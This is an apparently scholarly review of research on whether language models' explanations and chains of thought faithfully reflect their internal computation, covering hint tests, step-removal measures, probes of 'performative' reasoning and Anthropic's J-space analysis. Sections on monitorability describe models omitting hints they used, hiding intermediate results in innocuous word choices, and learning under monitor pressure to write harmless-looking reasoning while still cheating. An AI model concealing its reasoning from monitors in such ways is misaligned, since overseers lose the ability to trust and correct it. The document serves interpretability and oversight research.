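*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) also reports that models in ordinary use can describe a method correctly and still get the answer wrong. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger. When asked how to compare decimals, it described the procedure correctly and used the same two numbers as an example, this time getting them right. GPT-4o made the same error and also described the procedure correctly.

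Zhang gives three causes:

- The vector for a number blends all the contexts in which the number occurs. LLaMA2-7B continued "9.11 is a" with words like "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words like "decimal".
- Feedforward blocks can't multiply exactly, so they memorise patterns instead.
- Predicting the next token gives a network no way to use a procedure it can describe as a guide for carrying it out.

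He concludes that the split comes from the architecture and the training objective, and that greater scale, more data or better prompts won't remove it.

The last cause is close to the explanation Lindsey and colleagues give for Haiku, and it fits the experiments with hidden rules. The first two are meant to show that reliable calculation is impossible, a much stronger claim that looks wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model than the LLaMA2 Zhang examined, gets 98% of two-number sums right in a single pass and arranges numbers in an orderly helix. In Marjieh and colleagues' test-tube problems, which also required comparing numbers, GPT-4o almost never made the mistakes that were common in Llama 3.1 8B.

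The argument about multiplication is also too strict in requiring the network to output an exact product. The network only has to give the right token the highest score, and a close approximation is enough for that. Zhang limits his claims to models that work without tools or written steps, which he considers workarounds. Newer models routinely use both, so his account is more useful as a description of how some models fail in a single pass than as a forecast.

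### Explanations of ordinary answers

For most questions people ask chatbots, no one knows what method the model uses internally. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) check only whether the concepts named in an explanation were present in the model's activations or affected its answer.

They first used questions that take two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. A model that answers "Sweden" will probably explain that Ingmar Bergman directed the film and was Swedish. The method has three stages:

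1. A second language model extracts the linking concept, "Ingmar Bergman", from the explanation.
2. A tool called Patchscopes turns the activations from the original question into short descriptions.
3. The explanation counts as faithful if the linking concept appears in at least one of those descriptions.

For classifying news articles and legal clauses, the researchers used an intervention instead. They subtracted the direction for each concept named in the explanation from the activations and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. Faithfulness was the share of named concepts that passed this test. These are the scores for explanations of correct answers:

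| Model | Two-step questions | News articles | Legal clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% | 96% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69% | 74% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 87% | 95% |

The Gemma models' scores rose steadily with size on the two-step questions but not on the other tasks.

The score for two-step questions can be wrong in both directions. "Ingmar Bergman" may appear in the activations without contributing to the answer "Sweden", or it may contribute in a form that Patchscopes can't detect. Even when the largest Gemma answered correctly, the correct linking concept appeared in its activations only 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes use a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden. The explanation would then be right that Bergman directed the film but wrong about how the model reached its answer.

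The intervention is better evidence because it tests for an effect on the answer. But it tests only the concepts the explanation mentions, so an explanation that names one minor influence and leaves out the decisive one scores 100%. A high score also means little if intervening on most concepts, including those the explanation left out, would have affected the answer.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) presents the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, a large collection of model answers and explanations. Each part of a question has one score for its influence on the answer and another for its influence on the explanation. If a model's answer depended mostly on "chest pain" and its explanation mostly on "cholesterol", the two sets of scores would differ. Such differences are common, although the researchers reduced them with further training.

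However, agreement between the rankings wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful. Haiku's answer "95" and its story about carrying depend on the same four digits, so they could match perfectly on this measure. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank similarly argue that the usual tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

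### Predicting the model's next answer

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, without examining the model's inner workings. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) set out this test for language models. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer a different question. A good explanation should let the person infer the model's answers to many other questions, and those inferences should be correct.

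*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* illustrates the idea with heart disease. A model gives different diagnoses to two patients whose descriptions differ only in age, so age must have made the difference. Suppose an observer knows that the model cleared the first patient and tries to predict its diagnosis for the second. If the model's explanation is that the first patient's age kept the risk low, the observer can expect a different diagnosis for an older patient. If the explanation is only that cholesterol and blood pressure were normal, which is true of both patients, the observer will expect the same diagnosis again and be wrong.

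An observer may also predict well without any explanation, simply by assuming that similar patients get the same answer. The paper therefore measures accuracy with and without explanations and calculates how much of the possible improvement they deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they deliver 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30%. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them descriptions of people that differed in at most two details. Five models, some of them also among the 18, served as observers. Gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. (The models gave some of their explanations before the answer and some after it.)

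Between 5 and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, which the paper defines as all five observers making the wrong prediction after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates, while GPT-5.2 was at 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, so the stated principle can't explain both choices.

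Random variation accounts for some of the failures, because no explanation can help anyone predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. But for Gemma 3 27B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 91%, while the gain from the model's explanations was 34.9%.

In one comparison, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer (GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, for example). The replacements worked nearly as well. For Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the replacements, and across all five model families the difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. The paper treats this difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. That may be right,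 but most of the benefit evidently came from information any capable model could supply, such as which facts about a patient usually matter.

This kind of test also can't detect a wrongly described method if the method gives the right answers. Anyone who believed Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right.

If a test checks only whether an explanation mentions the decisive factor, an explanation can pass by mentioning everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2026) examines this conflict between short and complete explanations across 75 models, and how far it lets models game the scores. The overlong rules in the experiment by Liu and colleagues would do well on a test of this kind, though they were almost useless for predicting labels.

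### Unexpected behaviour in real chats

General knowledge works well on medical records and income data, since most people could guess which details matter. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) chose harder cases by searching real conversations for surprising behaviour. An AI agent then edited the prompts to find out what had caused the behaviour.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. For randomNum(10, 2), the possible results are 2 to 11, but Gemma gave 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Because of the original names, Gemma had treated 10 as an upper limit.

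The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour, then asked the model itself. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B answered clearly worse than Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. After training on thousands of similar questions, the Qwen models roughly matched it. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour were often wrong.

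Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that models had inside knowledge of themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions about one of the two models, and the other learned to predict that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. This fits the idea that explanations work best where a model's reasons are the ones people would expect, which is where users need explanations least. It doesn't directly contradict the small advantage in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which involved larger models and full explanations.

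## Whether written step-by-step reasoning carries the computation

A chain of thought is a more promising record of the model's reasoning than an explanation requested afterwards, because it comes before the answer. But people who call a chain of thought faithful may mean either that the model would have answered differently without it, or that it mentions everything important that influenced the answer.

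*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of written reasoning that could be needed for the answer but is incomplete. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the long side is 13 cm and that the three sides add up to 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may write the same steps but copy 32 into the last one and answer 32, without mentioning where the number came from. Changing the last step back to 30 would probably change the answer, so the text could still be needed, even though it leaves out the line that caused the mistake.

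Written reasoning can also be complete without being needed for the answer. A model that has memorised this triangle might write "I remember that the perimeter is 30 cm" and give the same answer if someone deleted that sentence.

### The hint test

The best-known evidence against chains of thought is that they can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option in every example question had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for a new question even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on newer models trained to reason in writing. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and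 DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and 498 multiple-choice questions. It works like this:

1. The model answers a question without a hint. Say it picks C.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the new answer is B, the case counts as influenced. If the model still picks C, or switches to D, the case drops out.
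4. For each influenced case, a grader reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score is then

faithfulness rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the hint / all influenced cases

Other hints presented B as the model's choice in an earlier conversation, as a value in a metadata tag, as the answer the automated grading system expected, or as information from unauthorised access to the answer key. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs that included one. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

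Acknowledgment also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in only 35.5% of cases, but the stolen answer key in 79.4%. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who reads chains of thought to catch cheating. But Young also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

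Models often acknowledge a hint in their chain of thought but not in their final answer. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who sees only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning, could miss most of these acknowledgements.

### Three graders, three scores

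Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the gap.

The definition alone makes a large difference. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Using the same list and passing the cases without a match to a panel of three language models gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. For some models, the differences were much larger:

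| Model | Patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first in the middle column and seventh in the last column, while OLMo ranks ninth and third. Seed-1.6-Flash ranks last with every grader.

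Suppose a chain of thought begins "The professor says B, but I should work this out myself" and then argues for B. The pattern list accepts it because it mentions the professor. Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the text presented the hint as a reason for the answer, so it might reject it. Of the 2,034 cases with the professor hint, both the panel method and Sonnet accepted 1,095. Only the panel method accepted another 883, and only Sonnet accepted another 2. They agreed on 56.5% of cases, which sounds better than it is, because two graders who accepted cases at random at the same rates would agree on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

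κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

Perfect agreement would give 1.

Each grader's standard suits a different purpose. A mention is enough for a safety team that wants to know whether a suspicious hint was present, but someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs the stricter standard. Young didn't check the graders against human labels, so it isn't clear how well any of them applies its own standard. A rate such as 39% or 89.9% depends on the hints and the grader used, so comparing rates from different studies is risky.

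### What a missing hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being inaccurate, because any readable text has to leave out most of what happens in the network. They ran the hint test on three small models, which left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it influenced the answer. They then applied two other tests to the chains of thought that omitted it.

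In one experiment, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many setups, and in 60% in one. In a second experiment, they trained the model to forget the content of a single step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

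These results are compatible with the hint test, because they measure whether the text or its content matters to the answer, while the hint test measures whether the text is complete. The text of the triangle solution with the copied 32 could matter to the answer and still be incomplete. The results do show that it is misleading to call everything that fails a hint test "unfaithful".

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, it was close to 90% with 16 samples. For the other two models it stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual markers it hardly rose at all. They take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that models often just abbreviate. That seems too generous. If a model mentioned the hint in one sample out of ten,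 the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

A user normally sees one sample, and nine times out of ten it would leave out the hint.

The causal analysis is more convincing. Even when a chain of thought didn't mention the hint, the hint affected the answer partly by changing what the model wrote in its reasoning.

### Removing steps

To test whether models need the steps they write, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of removals that changed it necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone, and call the share that was enough to recover the answer sufficiency. Their overall score is

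score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

One test item was a film review that read "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five steps and called the review negative whichever step the researchers removed. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps, and removing the one about the words "very, very" changed its answer to positive.

On school maths problems, removing a step changed the answer 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that only models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, really depend on their steps. Their result for Nemotron-Ultra doesn't fit this conclusion. They list it among the models without such training, but removing a step changed its answer 88.7% of the time on the same problems.

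A low score also doesn't show that the text is unnecessary. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps, yet removing a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. One likely reason is that later steps repeat earlier results. If "c² = 169" is removed from the triangle solution but "c = 13" remains, a model can still add up the sides.

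A high score can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting or rewording a step can produce text the model would never have written, so the answer may change because the text is unusual rather than because the step mattered.

One of the measures of necessity in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) is how much a model's answer probabilities shift when its chain of thought is removed. The shift was smaller for the model that the paper considered more faithful, and the paper concludes that the measure is biased. But it seems to have ranked the two models by what their chains of thought mentioned, and a model can mention more while depending less on its chain of thought.

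### Training for one measure

If all these tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them on one measure and trained the model towards the highest-scoring one. In half of the experiments, they also trained it away from the lowest-scoring one.

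Four of the measures involve editing the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler symbols, or rewording it. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on the measure that makes a model forget a step improved scores on the other kinds of measure more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. The gains were small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020 over all measures, depending on the training method, on scales that run up to 1.

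The clearest conflict was between the test that adds mistakes and the test that rewords. A model does well on the first if adding a mistake to its written reasoning changes its answer, and on the second if rewording that reasoning without changing its meaning does not. Training on added mistakes lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the models became more sensitive to any change in the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that includes this study, concludes that researchers should use the measures together rather than interchangeably. Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results depend so much on how a grader decides whether a model has acknowledged the hint.

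### Answers that appear before the reasoning ends

Activations offer a way to study the text without editing it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at many points in their chains of thought and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
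- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which option it had settled on, if any.

A probe that combines activations from all positions so far predicted the model's final answer to questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 88% accuracy, averaged over whole chains of thought. This figure comes from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers work. An ordinary probe, which reads the activation at one position, did little better than guessing.

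Most MMLU questions require little more than recall. For these, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. In one case, R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

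On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictions started out poor and improved together. To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose over the chain of thought. A value near 0 means they rose at the same rate.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
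| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For R1, the mismatch almost vanished on hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b it only halved, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when the model is already confident but the text doesn't show it. Goodfire adds that this doesn't imply deception. Part of the gap between the probe and Gemini is unavoidable, because Gemini could name an option only if the text pointed to one, and no text does that in its first sentence. A probe can also predict an answer before the model checks it. When the researchers stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95%, they cut 68% of the text on MMLU but kept only 96.7% of the original accuracy. The rest of the text was therefore mostly unnecessary, though it evidently helped with a few questions.

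Remarks such as "wait" were somewhat informative. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2% of R1's steps on MMLU questions where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% on the other questions. The paper's abstract says that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, which overstates a difference of about two to one. Individual remarks didn't reliably coincide with a shift in the probe's prediction.

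### The argument that hard problems need text

The difference between easy and hard questions is what one would expect if models could do only so much without writing. Several papers from 2025, including Emmons and colleagues' *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, build a case for reading chains of thought on this idea. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

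1. In a single pass through its layers, a model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence.
2. Some problems need more steps in sequence than that.
3. Only the token that the model writes goes back to the bottom layer.
4. To solve such a problem, the model therefore has to write down intermediate results.
5. If the words have their usual meaning, a reader can follow those results.

If a harmful plan is complicated enough to need written steps, a monitor that reads the text has a chance of catching it. Kimi's dependence on written steps for school maths gives some support to the fourth step, as does Anthropic's finding that writing steps down makes a model rely less on its J-space, a part of its activations tied to words it is disposed to produce.

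The number of problems the second premise covers depends on how much a model can compute in one pass. Llama 3.1 8B adds two numbers below 100 almost perfectly without writing out any steps. In Boppana and colleagues' tests, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 had its MMLU answers available much earlier than smaller models trained to imitate it. A larger model may be able to answer immediately where a smaller one has to write out steps, so the argument covers fewer problems as models improve.

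The necessity argument also applies only to steps that don't fit into a single forward pass. Following a hint takes very little computation, since the model only has to favour the hinted answer. A model could need to write out every line of a long derivation and still not mention the hint that determined its answer. The necessity argument is therefore consistent with the poor results on hint tests.

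The third premise is true of the standard design that most language models share, but developers can change that design. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth passes activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can perform more steps in sequence without writing any text. OpenAI confirmed that Astra's monitorability, roughly how much an observer can learn from its reasoning, had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". If Forkast is right about the design, recurrent depth is a plausible cause of the decrease, but the decrease alone doesn't prove that it is the cause.

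The fifth premise is the easiest to challenge, because text can help a model without meaning what it seems to mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after training to write rows of dots before answering. Other models trained on wrong or random intermediate steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Each dot gives the network another position to work at, but because the dots are identical, they carry no results back to the bottom layer. Dots can therefore help with work that the network can do in parallel, but they can't replace a long sequence of dependent steps, so they weaken the argument less than they seem to.

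A model could encode intermediate results in ordinary-looking words. For example, it might write "so" when a result is even and "thus" when it is odd, which would pass on one bit of information that no reader would notice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can hide reasoning in text this way. Training can also make the text less informative without any such code. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for chains of thought that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat.

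### Explanation or evidence

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the written reasoning didn't reflect the model's real reasoning. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

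Besides the hint tests, they cite errors that models correct without comment. In one illustration, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 cm, then uses the correct 13 when adding up the perimeter, so anyone following the written steps would get a different answer. They also argue that the problem may lie in the architecture. A network does many things in parallel and may reach the same result by several routes, while text describes one route in sequence. For example, a model asked for the square root of 144 may recall the answer and calculate it at the same time. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12.

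The architectural argument shows that no chain of thought can describe everything in the network. But Barez and colleagues themselves say it doesn't have to, as long as it names the important causes and correctly describes how they relate. A model can do that even if it processes information in parallel. For example, it could accurately write "I remembered this and also checked it". The omitted hints and silent corrections are stronger evidence, because they show that models leave out causes they could easily have named.

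The usual reply is that a chain of thought can be useful without being a full explanation. Barez and colleagues largely accept this and recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. They differ from Zaman and Srivastava mostly in emphasis, since both groups want other tests alongside the text.

How much the gaps matter depends on the use. A company that scans millions of chains of thought for signs of cheating still benefits if only half of the cheating shows up in the text. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug has only one chain of thought to read, and can't tell from its wording whether it leaves out the real reason.

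## Which internal contents a model can put into words

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel paths but described neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the concept of a spider to work out a number of legs, and it would probably mention a spider if asked how it got the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests why the two cases differ. It argues that a model can readily put only a small part of its internal contents into words, and that it also uses this part for some of the reasoning it doesn't write down. The researchers call this part the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical tool they used to find it.

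### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which showed "spider" partway up Gemma 3 4B, applies the network's last step to an activation *h* from a lower layer:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

Here *W* is the table of learned lists that the network uses to score the tokens, and norm is the rescaling it applies just before using *W*.

The logit lens assumes that a direction stands for the same word at every layer. This is roughly true near the top of the network, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. The readouts degrade further down. When Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to answer "red", the logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58 (on a scale where the top layer is 100).

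The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first translates the activation into the form it would tend to have at the top. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation when one number of the lower activation increases slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed these slopes for 1,000 text excerpts and averaged them:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, *t*)

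The average covers every position *t* in every excerpt and, for each *t*, the same position and all later positions *t*′. Later positions matter because a concept may affect a word that comes much further on. The readout is then a ranking of all tokens:

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

If *J*ₗ left every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Slopes from a single text would mostly show what the model does with a concept in that text. Suppose a direction for "spider" raises the scores of two tokens by these invented amounts:

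| Text | "spider" | "8" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about legs | 1 | 3 |
| A story set in an attic | 2 | 0 |
| An article on phobias | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **1** |

The average links the direction to "spider" because the direction makes that word more likely across many situations. From the question about legs alone, it would seem to represent "8".

An older method, the tuned lens, also learns a translation for each layer, but it is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On the Mars question, it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Across six kinds of prompt with a known unspoken step, the J-lens found that step more often than the tuned lens or the logit lens, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the six.

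### What counts as the J-space

The J-lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. A model has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions could produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to sums of at most *k* token directions, using only positive weights, where *k* is usually no higher than 25.

In the earlier example, the directions for "cat", "Paris" and "tax" lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Weighted sums of two of them reach every point in the plane, but if *k* is 1, the J-space is only three rays from the origin. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder lies outside it.

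To estimate how many directions are active at once, the researchers added directions to their approximation of an activation until another one improved it no more than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 directions, which explained at most 10% of the variation in activations after subtracting what random directions explained.

Twenty-five active words represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words appear together. After the model had read only "shark", the readout also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read lists of 80 unrelated words, the readout at any given comma contained about six of the words read so far, counting all the relevant layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, the readout contained nearly all 80 after the first few, including words the model hadn't reached yet, so the model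 had evidently picked up the category rather than stored the list.

The readouts are useful only between about layers 38 and 92. Below that range they are mostly noise, and above it they show the next token.

To test what these contents do, the researchers exchange two words inside an activation. They put the directions for the two words side by side in a matrix *V* and compute

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(swap(*c*) − *c*)

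Multiplying the activation by the pseudoinverse *V*⁺ gives the weights *c* of the two words in the activation, and "swap" exchanges these weights. For example, if "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (3.6, 0.8, 5) contains "spider" with weight 3 and "ant" with weight 1. Exchanging the weights gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third entry stays the same because it is 0 for both words.

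### Naming a concept

In the simplest experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". After the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

This result is close to guaranteed, since the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model writes. A better test starts from a representation found without the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, built from 16 token directions, and the remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6–7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swap with each across 14 categories, such as sports, countries and animals.

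| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% |

An item can reach the top five without becoming the model's answer, so the model would have named the new item in fewer than 59% of cases. The contrast with 5% is still large. That 5% disappeared when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so the remainder had worked only by bringing the concept back into the J-space. They found a similar contrast with concept injection, in which they added a concept to the model's activations and asked what it noticed.

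Instructions can also put a concept into the J-space. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the readout. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared and then, at higher layers, "seven". Instructions were poor at keeping a concept out. Telling the model not to think about something left the concept in the J-space about as often as mentioning it did, though calling the concept irrelevant worked better.

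The contents of the J-space can also differ from how the rest of the model's activations represent a text. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens ranking. The output of a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely changed, although it changed a lot for real Python code. If the model said it was treating the code as Python, the statement would match its J-space, but the rest of its activations would still represent JavaScript.

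### Steps that the model doesn't write

Swapping one concept for another inside a model tests whether the model reasons with the concept, not just whether it can report it. In one of many such tests, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". On 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate fact, swapping that fact for another of the same kind produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

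In successful trials, swapping the intermediate fact ("spider" for "ant") took effect earlier than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the first swap doesn't change the answer directly, which could happen if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". In that case, both swaps should work at the same layers.

The researchers repeated this test with representations found without the lens. They computed these for 90 questions by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate fact in different ways. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the J-space part fixed, the 28% fell to 6%. So the remainder matters more for reasoning than for naming a concept, though again mostly through its influence on the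 J-space.

The J-space can also contain words the model plans to use later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, which suggests that the model was using the planned rhyme to choose what led up to it.

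For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively higher layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 gave 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The readout also contained "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the J-space and only its result enters. Sonnet might therefore be able to report correctly that it had reached 21 without comparable access to how it got there.

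The same edit can change a model's answers to several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But swaps of this kind succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked for 42 of 48 questions about countries and, at normal strength, for none of the 48 about numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not line up with the directions for number words.

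### Using information without reporting it

The clearest evidence that reportable and automatic processing are separate comes from tasks that need the same information. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question that followed.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
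| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
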